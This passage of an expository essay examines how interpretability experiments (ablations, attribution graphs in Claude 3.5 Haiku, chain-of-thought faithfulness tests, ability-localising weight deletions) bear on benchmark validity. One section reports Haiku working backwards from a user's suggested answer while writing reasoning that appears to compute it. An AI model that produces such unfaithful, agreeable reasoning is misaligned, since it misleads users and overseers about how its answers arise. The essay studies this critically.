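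Researchers can also be wrong to join separate causal findings into a chain. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an attribute may change some internal state, and that state may affect the score, even though the attribute makes no difference to the score. Researchers need to test the whole path from attribute to score, as well as each step.

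A large drop is also ambiguous, because every ability may depend on the removed component. The extreme case is a super weight, a single weight whose removal ruins the model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, re-examined the super weights that Yu and colleagues reported in 2025. They measured the damage with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

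Setting the super weights to zero in OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion weights, multiplied its perplexity by 3,663. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice school science questions, fell from 60.65% to 27.0%, close to guessing. These few weights resemble the power supply in the earlier example of a background condition. The model depends on them for nearly everything, so the drop in accuracy does not show that they contain its knowledge of science.

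The larger OLMo-7B shows how such damage can look selective. Its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on the science test ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model can still choose the likeliest of four given answers after damage that ruins its text generation. Comparing a writing test with ARC-Easy could therefore make the weights seem to serve writing in particular. A fair test of selectivity needs tasks that are about equally sensitive to general damage. Critical weights are also hard to recognise by size alone. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models, they saw no measurable effect.

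### Remedies and their limits

Removing several components at once prevents them from compensating for one another. Choosing which ones to remove is difficult because GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues shorten the search by starting from heads already known to matter, the name movers. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows.

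This ranking places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact network did so 67% of the time. The ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to 40%.

However, the method can't find backups for a component that nobody has identified. Ablating many components together also pushes a network further from its ordinary states, which makes general damage a more serious rival explanation. Comparisons with unrelated tests and random deletions therefore matter even more than they do for a single component.

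Freezing later components at their original outputs prevents them from responding to the damage. Freezing all of them leaves only the direct effect, while freezing some can show which ones offset the damage. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the heads their method had identified as backups, the logit difference fell sharply. But freezing all later components also blocks the contributions that a component normally makes through them, which would make the S-inhibition heads look almost useless.

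Resample ablation avoids some side effects of zero ablation. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit through normalisation alone, even when the head had been raising it. They therefore advise against zero ablation. Both they and McGrath and colleagues still observed self-repair when using resample ablation. Its results are also noisy, and McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts.

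The effect of a resample ablation also depends on the replacement prompt. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task, an activation from another true statement may leave most of the signal for "true" in place, whereas one from a false statement may reverse it. Two researchers could therefore both report a resample ablation of the same neuron but have removed very different amounts of the signal.

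Another remedy is to ablate everything outside a set of components, to test whether the set is sufficient for the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their circuit, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. Mueller also recommends activating a component on prompts where it is normally inactive, to see whether the behaviour appears.

A sufficient circuit may still be incomplete, because if either of two groups of heads can do the task, each passes the sufficiency test without the other. A smaller version of the circuit, without the backups or the negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference, closer than the larger circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network and checking whether the two still performed alike. The circuit passed when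 they removed randomly chosen heads or whole classes of heads. But a search designed to find failures produced differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out parts that the network can use.

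## Two-step questions inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

The name-completion circuit explains how GPT-2 Small picks out a name already in the prompt, but tests of reasoning usually require more than that. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model might take the same two steps, or it might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin. The answer is correct either way, so only the response process can show which the model did.

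In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### A replacement model and an attribution graph

Because single neurons often play several roles, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model, in which more interpretable units do the work of the MLPs. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method, which works as follows:

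1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs. It does this with 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
2. Run a prompt through Haiku. Keep its attention patterns fixed, and add back whatever the features failed to reproduce. The replacement model now gives exactly the same output as Haiku on this prompt.
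3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard the contributions that make little difference. What remains is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand, for example all those that concern Texas.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the Dallas features activate the Texas features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. This group and the Texas group together make "Austin" more probable. Besides this two-step path, the graph contains a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

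### Substituting another state

The graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer as Haiku in a different way. So after labelling and grouping the features, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself.

The researchers first inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Without intervention, Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. With the Dallas features inhibited, it still tended to name state capitals, but wrong ones such as Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). General damage to the model would not explain such selective effects.

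They then inhibited the Texas features and activated those for another place, which they had found by running a similar prompt about a different city. If Haiku uses the intermediate answer, it should now name the capital of the new place. It did so in all five cases they report:

| Features added | City in the other prompt | Strength | Haiku's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
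| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Substitution is a better test than deletion here because it predicts a particular new answer, which few rival explanations would also predict.

Haiku's answer depends on both the state and the kind of place the prompt asks for. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave completions that were not capitals. This is evidence against the possibility that, because "California" and "Sacramento" often occur together, the California features promote "Sacramento" whatever the question.

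The strength of the interventions is a weaker part of the evidence. Features for places outside the United States had to be set to 8× strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt. Such large changes could activate normally dormant pathways, but to explain the results, those pathways would have to produce the correct capital each time.

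The substitutions also don't measure how much the shortcut contributes to the ordinary answer. The researchers pushed the Texas features below zero and the new features above their usual level. This showed that the intermediate step can control the answer, but did not show that it normally outweighs the shortcut. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, goes further, describing the result as combining facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The paper itself concludes that two-step reasoning and the shortcut coexist.

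The shortcut might be partly a product of the method. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy network with a known multi-step circuit, which a cross-layer transcoder can represent as a sum of one-step circuits. The penalty that keeps most features inactive can encourage this. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but such a bias would exaggerate shortcuts and hide intermediate steps, so it would cast more doubt on the direct connection from Dallas to Austin than on the path through Texas.

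### Where the method gives no answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present only successes, call them a biased sample, and make no claim about how common the mechanisms are. They say that even in these cases the graphs capture a small fraction of what Haiku does.

Some of the gaps matter a lot for benchmarks. Each graph explains a single output token, and the researchers had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. If the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B, a graph can show that Haiku attended to option B without showing how it determined that B was correct. Validity researchers would want to see that step for many benchmarks.

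The work is also slow. Anthropic estimated that each prompt takes a few hours of human effort, even when it is only tens of words long, and part of that effort is grouping features, which is subjective. This makes it impractical to check a benchmark of a thousand questions.

### Hidden two-step reasoning across many questions

A year earlier, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) wrote 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types and gave them to three sizes of LLaMA-2. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for which the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder.

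To test the first step, they took the activation at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it directly into token probabilities, as if it came from the last layer. They then replaced the song with "Thriller", or "the singer" with "a plagiarist". If the model had identified the singer, the first token of "Stevie Wonder" should be more probable with the original wording.

To test the second step, they adjusted the activation slightly in the direction that makes this token more probable. If the model uses the intermediate answer, its predictions should become more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This comparison works even when the model doesn't know who Stevie Wonder's mother is.

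The table shows the percentage of prompts with the expected change, at the layer where it was most frequent. Chance is 50% in every row.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, different song or other subject | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First step, different relation | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Second step | 64 | 65 | 61 |

Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded together on at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. Yang and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence of two-step reasoning. But if the tests' separate success rates of 71% and 64% were unrelated, both would succeed about 45% of the time (0.71 × 0.64), so the joint figure adds little to the separate ones. The tests also count only the direction of a change, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

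The averages combine very different results for different types of question. In the 70B model, both tests succeeded on more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types. Yang and colleagues think their figures may be a lower bound, because they tested one pathway and one layer at a time, and a model could retrieve the same information in other ways.

Correct answers can also come from shortcuts, which *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tries to exclude. One of its example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to recall the year, 1984, and then the host, but it could guess the United States because her name and that country often appear together in its training data. A fair test therefore leaves out questions whose subject and answer often appear together.

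Wrong answers can mislead as well. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues studied two-step questions with back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and lets the model continue from there. This gives the model more layers to finish a step. Back-patching corrected some wrong answers, and in the LLaMA models it worked more often at the last token of the prompt than at the end of the description of the intermediate answer.

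In these cases the model had the information it needed but had too few layers left to use it. Biran and colleagues tried many pairs of layers, so some of the corrections may be due to chance. Still, a tester who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the model lacked one of the facts or could not combine them.

Back-patching also assumes that earlier layers complete the first step and later layers the second. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models generally follow that order. If they don't, a late or missing intermediate answer is weaker evidence that the model skipped a step.

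### When the model writes out its steps

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next, so part of the response process is text that researchers can read and change without knowing anything about features. But the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a calculation that it can't do reliably, floor(5 × cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. They added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The attribution graph suggested that Haiku had worked backwards, dividing the 4 in the prompt by 5 to get 0.8. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made Haiku less likely to write 0.8.

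When the researchers changed the user's claimed answer to 1, 2 or 3, Haiku's written steps led to that number instead. On the easy problem 5 × √0.64, Haiku arrived at 4 whatever the user claimed.

The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. Haiku therefore got the question right when the user suggested 3, although its method was no better than when the user suggested 4. Scoring only the final answer would have given Haiku credit for mathematics.

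Researchers can also test written reasoning without opening the model. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several ways of doing so:

- cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer immediately
- inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from it
- rewording the reasoning while keeping its meaning
- replacing it with meaningless filler

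If a model gives the same answer when most of its written reasoning is missing, that text probably contributed little to the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that how much answers depended on the text varied greatly from task to task, and that larger models often depended on it less. The larger models may have done more of the reasoning internally, as Haiku seems to do with Dallas, so they didn't necessarily reason less.

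Altering text raises problems similar to those of ablation. A model may correct an inserted mistake or write a deleted step again later, much as later heads can offset the loss of an earlier one. The altered passage may also be something the model would never write.

Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, reduced this last problem by resampling. They had the model continue many times from just before a sentence, so that it wrote its own alternatives, and compared the final answers with those that followed the original sentence. For example, if 80 of 100 continuations after the original sentence end in the answer 12, but only 30 of 100 do after alternatives with a different meaning, the choice of sentence makes a difference of 50 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to affect the answer more than those that carried out a calculation.

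These experiments give good evidence that written steps can cause answers, but a step can cause an answer without being sound. In the cosine example, Haiku's "0.8" probably influenced its final answer, because Haiku then multiplied it by 5. An experimenter who changed 0.8 to 0.6 might well see the answer change from 4 to 3 and conclude that the reasoning was genuine. But this test would not show that the 0.8 came from the user's claim. To find that out, the experimenter also has to vary the prompt, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

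### From two steps to an ability to reason

The Dallas experiment identifies an attribute that causes Haiku's answer, namely which U.S. state the model has derived from the prompt. This attribute is temporary, like a board position in Othello-GPT, whereas a reasoning benchmark is supposed to measure a lasting trait.

The substitutions provide some evidence of a more general ability. The same "say a capital" mechanism worked with features for five different places, including an empire that no longer exists, so Haiku seems to have a reusable way of getting from a place to its capital. However, this might be specific to capitals. Yang and colleagues found differences between types of question, which suggest that models can combine some kinds of facts much more readily than others. If so, "two-step reasoning" may be a collection of narrow abilities, and the average score would depend heavily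 on which kinds of question the test maker chose.

Models' scores also differ for other reasons. A model can fail a two-step question because it lacks one of the facts, or because it completes the first step too late to use the result. It can also succeed through a shortcut. Test makers can account for missing facts by asking about each fact separately and counting only the questions for which the model knows both. They can detect shortcuts by choosing questions on which the shortcut leads to a different answer, as the designers of the balance-scale items did with children's strategies. Neither method addresses failures of timing, which depend partly on how many layers a model has.

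Even then, combining two remembered facts is a small part of what people mean by reasoning. Solving an unfamiliar logic puzzle may involve keeping track of several possibilities and abandoning those that fail, and the Dallas graph doesn't show Haiku doing that. To support a claim about reasoning in general, researchers would need an intervention that changes scores on many kinds of reasoning problems together.

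## Ten benchmarks tested by deleting weights tied to named abilities

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues tried to intervene on broad abilities such as deductive reasoning. They deleted the weights that seemed to support each ability and recorded how far a model's scores fell on ten well-known benchmarks. On the causal account, a model that loses some of its deductive reasoning should score lower on a valid test of it. The method could therefore test a benchmark's validity directly, if the deleted weights do support the named ability.

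### From questions to deleted weights

Kim and colleagues adapted ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben also uses. Seven are kinds of reasoning: analogical, commonsense, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal. The other three are contextual recall (finding details in a passage), long-term knowledge (remembering facts about the world) and semantic relationships (working out how the people or things in a passage are related).

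They took the same steps for each ability:

1. Have the language model o4-mini write 2,000 four-choice questions that call for the ability. One analogy question, for example, asks what completes "Light : Dark :: Truth : ?".
2. Calculate how important each MLP weight is for answering these questions.
3. Set the most important 1.024% of MLP weights to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the study, this removes roughly 58 million weights.
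4. Give the damaged model all ten benchmarks.

The formula in the second step is

importance = |∂L/∂θ × θ|

where θ is the weight and L is the loss, which rises as the model gives the correct answers less probability. The gradient ∂L/∂θ is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. Multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1.

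The estimate only roughly predicts the effect of a large deletion. It covers one weight at a time, but the effects of individual weights may not add up when 58 million are deleted together. It also does not account for the direction of the change, so a weight that makes the answers worse can rank as high as one that makes them better.

The result for each ability and benchmark is an Ability Impact Score:

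impact score = (P − P_ablated) / (P − P_chance)

P is the original model's accuracy, P_ablated is its accuracy after the deletion, and P_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. If accuracy on a four-choice benchmark falls from 75% to 65%, the score is (75 − 65) / (75 − 25) = 0.2. A score of 1 means the deletion reduced accuracy to chance, and a negative score means accuracy rose.

### What the benchmarks seemed to depend on

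The table shows the largest and smallest impact scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The averages were calculated from the published scores. The first four benchmarks require written answers, and the other six are multiple-choice.

| Benchmark | Task | Largest score | Smallest score | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | Long-term knowledge, 0.091 | Temporal, 0.044 | 0.068 |
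| NQ-Open | General-knowledge questions | Spatial, 0.094 | Inductive, 0.019 | 0.070 |
| HumanEval | Writing Python functions | Semantic relationships, 0.328 | Deductive, 0.047 | 0.193 |
| MBPP | Writing short Python programs | Inductive, 0.132 | Contextual recall and deductive, 0.092 | 0.113 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | Analogical, 0.040 | Commonsense and long-term knowledge, 0.008 | 0.021 |
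| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | Inductive, 0.041 | Quantitative, 0.024 | 0.032 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions about a passage | Commonsense and temporal, 0.033 | Long-term knowledge, −0.010 | 0.013 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Logic puzzles | Quantitative, 0.069 | Analogical, 0.011 | 0.045 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Inductive, 0.034 | Semantic relationships and temporal, −0.002 | 0.014 |
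| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | Inductive, 0.064 | Commonsense and semantic relationships, 0.026 | 0.042 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities, and that benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different ones. They also conclude that programming needs the widest range of abilities, and that an ability a task doesn't need can lower the score.

Taken at face value, the scores suggest that many labels are wrong. The quantitative weights rank joint sixth of ten for GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, and the deductive weights rank fifth for LogiQA. No deletion affected CommonsenseQA less than deleting the commonsense weights did. Logical Deduction fits its label better, since the deductive weights rank a very close second there, with a score of 0.068.

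But most of these scores are small. Outside the two programming benchmarks, no deletion removed as much as a tenth of the model's advantage over guessing. For LogiQA, the gap between the deductive weights and the two leading sets is 0.014, which is at most 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, even if the undamaged model answered every question correctly.

The scores also aren't shares of a total, although the paper describes the method as decomposing performance. HumanEval's ten scores add up to 1.93, so the damage from different deletions must have overlapped.

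General damage to the model could explain some of the pattern. Each of the four benchmarks with written answers has a higher average than any of the six multiple-choice ones. Subramanian and colleagues found that a damaged model can still choose among given answers when it can no longer write properly, and correcting for chance doesn't remove that difference. MBPP's scores, which range only from 0.092 to 0.132, may mean that programming needs nearly every ability, or that writing a working program is easy to disrupt, whichever weights are missing.

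The negative scores are even weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues report that deleting the weights for long-term knowledge, semantic relationships or quantitative reasoning raised LogiQA accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. They suggest that outside knowledge leads the model to choose plausible answers that don't follow from the passage. However, the most negative published score, −0.0098, corresponds to a gain of at most 0.74 points, because accuracy on a four-choice test can exceed chance by at most 75 points. The gains on WinoGrande are at most 0.08 points. Without margins of error, changes this small don't establish that any ability was lowering accuracy.

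### Two readings of the GSM8K result

For two of the ten abilities, Kim and colleagues also give the model's accuracy on GSM8K and NQ-Open before and after the deletion. The impact scores can therefore be recalculated, with a chance level of zero for both benchmarks:

| Weights deleted | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recalculated score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
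| Quantitative reasoning | GSM8K | 77.3% | 74.22% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Contextual recall | GSM8K | 77.3% | 73.54% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Quantitative reasoning | NQ-Open | 17.89% | 13.57% | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Contextual recall | NQ-Open | 17.89% | 12.02% | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The recalculated scores differ from the published ones, especially for NQ-Open, and the paper doesn't explain why. In both sets, deleting the quantitative weights hurt GSM8K slightly less than deleting the contextual-recall weights did. Deleting the quantitative weights also hurt GSM8K less than it hurt NQ-Open, a test of general knowledge, in both sets. The recalculated scores for the two tests differ sixfold partly because the original model's accuracy on NQ-Open was low, and dividing by a low number makes a small loss look large. But accuracy also fell by more percentage points on NQ-Open, 4.3 compared with 3.1 on GSM8K.

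GSM8K may not depend mainly on quantitative ability. Its problems are stories with easy arithmetic, and a model has to keep track of who has what and which numbers matter. An example from Kim and colleagues fits this reading. A worker walks for five minutes in each hour of an eight-hour day, and the question is how many minutes she walks in five days. The original model correctly answered 200. A damaged model converted the working day into 480 minutes, multiplied by five minutes and then by five days, and answered 12,000. It multiplied correctly but set up the problem wrongly. However, Kim and colleagues don't specify which ability's weights were missing in this example.

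Alternatively, the deleted weights may hold none of the model's quantitative ability, or only a small part of it. This would explain why deleting them lowered scores more on a general-knowledge test than on a mathematics test. Other parts of the network may also have offset the loss, as the backup heads did in GPT-2.

The restriction to MLP weights makes this second reading more plausible. Kim and colleagues also selected the top 1.024% from all the weights, including attention weights. Deleting the quantitative set then reduced GSM8K accuracy to 9.02%, an impact score of 0.88. They rejected this version because the model wrote repetitive nonsense after the deletion and because deleting the contextual-recall set did almost as much damage. Those are good reasons, but quantitative reasoning may still depend partly on attention, which moves information between the numbers in a problem.

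Testing the deletion of the quantitative weights on new quantitative questions could help decide between the readings. If the deletion greatly lowered scores on those questions but hardly affected GSM8K, that would support the first reading. If it hardly affected the new questions either, the low score for GSM8K would not be evidence about the benchmark. Kim and colleagues don't report how any deletion affected any of the ten question sets.

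### Locating an ability by its own test

The method uses the same generated questions to locate the weights and to define the ability. If "quantitative reasoning" means only whatever the chosen weights contribute to those 2,000 questions, then the weights support quantitative reasoning by definition. This is the circularity that Borgstede and colleagues described, with a set of weights in place of a test score. To avoid it, a researcher needs evidence about the weights from tests that were not used to select them.

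To check the labels, Kim and colleagues gave ten volunteers 50 questions each and asked them to choose one of the ten abilities for each question. The volunteers were postgraduate students or early-career researchers in their twenties. They chose the intended label 92.2% of the time, with results for individual abilities ranging from 74% to 100%. This is evidence about which ability people think a question needs, but a model may answer the question in another way. For instance, a question written to require deduction may have one option that sounds more sensible than the others.

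Some questions may also have been paired with the wrong answer. In the sample question for semantic relationships, Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Charlie's teacher, and the task is to say who Alice is to Charlie. The listed answer is "His grandmother", but the correct option is "Not related". Kim and colleagues gave o4-mini examples like this to imitate, so it could have repeated the error in other questions.

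The same model wrote all 20,000 questions in the same four-choice format. Weights that help a model read such questions and pick an option could therefore rank highly for every ability. Kim and colleagues refer to distinct clusters of weights for different abilities but give no figures for how much the ten sets overlap.

Testing each of the ten damaged models on new questions for all ten abilities could address most of these problems. Ideally, other people would write the questions and use another format. If the labels are right, each deletion should damage the ability it targets more than the other nine. Some damage to related abilities would not count against the labels, since human abilities overlap too.

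### Agreement between the three models

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They argue that all three models have broadly consistent profiles. If so, the results are less likely to depend on peculiarities of one network.

For each benchmark, they rescaled the ten impact scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared two models at a time with

similarity = 1 − ½ [D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)]

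Here p and q are the two models' profiles, treated as probability distributions, m is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.64. Kim and colleagues point out that all exceed 0.5, but they don't show that unrelated profiles would score 0.5.

The reported average similarity may not mean that two models rank the abilities alike. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ten rescaled scores are evenly spaced in both models but in exactly opposite orders, so that the most important ability in one model is the least important in the other. With logarithms to base 2, which make the measure run from 0 to 1, the similarity is 0.64, the same as the reported average.

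The average therefore doesn't show that the three models agree, though it doesn't show that they disagree either, because real profiles are not evenly spaced. A rank correlation would be easier to interpret, because it is around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. The rescaling also stretches MBPP's nearly equal scores over the same range as HumanEval's, which magnifies any random differences among the MBPP scores.

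### Comparing the damage with other deletions

Kim and colleagues also don't compare their deletions with random ones. They tried deleting shares of the weights from 0.001% to 4.096% and chose 1.024%, the smallest that gave a clear signal for particular abilities without unnecessary harm to others. But without a random comparison, it is difficult to tell how much of the signal comes from losing an ability and how much from losing any 58 million weights.

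Even deleting the same number of random weights would not be an entirely fair comparison. The importance formula multiplies the gradient by the weight, so it tends to select large weights, which may matter more for everything. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026), a study of programming ability, uses a better control. It compares deleting a set of coding weights with deleting the same number of other weights of matching size. Only deleting the coding weights eliminated the models' ability to write code. Accuracy on HellaSwag stayed within a few points of the original, and perplexity on ordinary text less than doubled. HellaSwag is multiple-choice, so stable accuracy alone would be weak evidence, but the modest rise in perplexity suggests that the models could still predict ordinary text fairly well.

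AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, avoided this circularity by borrowing the localiser, a short experiment neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. People read sentences and strings of made-up words, and the areas that respond more to the sentences count as language areas. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They then picked the 1% of units (single numbers in each layer's output) that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the made-up words.

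The localiser contains no questions, so these units were not selected for helping a model answer them. AlKhamissi and colleagues then tested ten models on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding. Ablating the most language-selective 0.125% of units clearly lowered the scores, while ablating the same number of random units had little effect. Models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox" sensibly after losing the most language-selective 1% of their units, but they still could after losing a random 1%.

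This is good evidence that the units matter for language, but removing them affects more than language. People with damage to their language areas often keep their arithmetic and general reasoning. But AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a language model without its language units can't do any task given to it in words. Removing the units would therefore also lower scores on a mathematics benchmark, even though it isn't a test of language in any useful sense.

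The same approach worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find units for demanding thought, and stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs to find units for theory of mind. Ablating the first group impaired mathematics as expected in only three of ten models, and ablating the second impaired answers to questions about characters' beliefs as expected in only four.

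In a larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. The results were more discouraging. Ablating the 1% of units that the localisers ranked highest did no more damage than ablating random units. On a mathematics benchmark, the lowest-ranked units mattered more. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the arithmetic units lowered scores more than ablating the theory-of-mind units.

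Neuroscientists had used these localisers successfully on people, so their labels had better support than those of most generated question sets. The localisers still failed to identify the right units in the models. Jamaa and colleagues discovered this only because they included control units and also tested the arithmetic units on the theory-of-mind benchmarks. *Benchmark Profiling* could contain the same kind of mislabelling, and no one could detect it from the published results.

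### Testing each task's neurons on other tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) carried out this cross-check on a large scale. They collected 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

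For each task, they estimated how much every MLP neuron contributes to the difference between the two answers and picked the top 0.1%. They then gave the model a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with their values from the other question in the pair. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across six models.

| Domain of the task that identified the neurons | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
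|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This design answers the circularity objection, because Han and colleagues never tested neurons on the task used to identify them. General damage is also an unlikely explanation, since they chose the same share of neurons each time and disabling each group did most of its damage within that group's domain. Replacing the activations with averages or zeros gave similar results.

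The results for formal reasoning come closer to the broad intervention that a claim about reasoning needs. They suggest that some neurons contribute to several kinds of formal problem, so scores on those problems partly share a cause. But arithmetic in two different formats counts as two tasks in the same domain, and such similar tasks may account for much of the 32%. The four separate domains also make it less likely that a single "reasoning" ability underlies all the scores. If Han and colleagues are right, a benchmark that mixes physical, social and formal problems combines the effects of several attributes.

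Their results also differ from those of the earlier localiser studies, perhaps because Han and colleagues selected neurons differently. They estimated each neuron's effect on the answer, whereas a localiser finds units that are more active in one condition, which may not help produce the answer. Their models were also mostly larger, with 24 to 123 billion weights, and a model has to be able to do the tasks before such a division can appear. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

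Whether an ablation looks selective also depends on the size of the parts ablated. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests circuits made of either whole attention heads and MLP blocks or single MLP neurons. It covers six tasks, including addition and two sets of science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. With whole heads and blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, so a researcher who ablated only the addition circuit could easily have mistaken general-purpose parts for an addition mechanism.

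Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, in line with Han and colleagues' results. But different questions within a task relied mostly on different neurons. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's questions made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical question. On most tasks, ablating these shared neurons still did far more damage than ablating random ones. These models may therefore use a small set of shared neurons for addition, while most of the neurons that matter differ from one sum to the next.

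Li and Subramani also compared two formulas for estimating importance, measuring overlap as the share of parts in either circuit that belong to both. For whole heads and blocks, the circuits that the two formulas gave for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that one of the formulas gave for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of formula thus affected the circuit more than the choice of task. Kim and colleagues used a single formula to select all their weights, so another formula might have produced quite different profiles of the same ten benchmarks.

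## Separating memorised answers from reasoned ones

Han and colleagues impaired language while largely sparing formal reasoning by disabling one set of neurons, and did the reverse by disabling another. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. The study did not include factual recall, so it leaves open whether a model's correct answers come from memory or from reasoning.

Memory can raise a reasoning score even when the model has a document to reason from. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real entities in documents with fictitious ones. All nine models it tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacement. When the answers stayed the same, only three did significantly worse, so unfamiliar names alone probably don't explain the drop.

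### What a double dissociation rules out

*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, contrasting damage to Broca's area, which impairs speaking, with damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs understanding speech.

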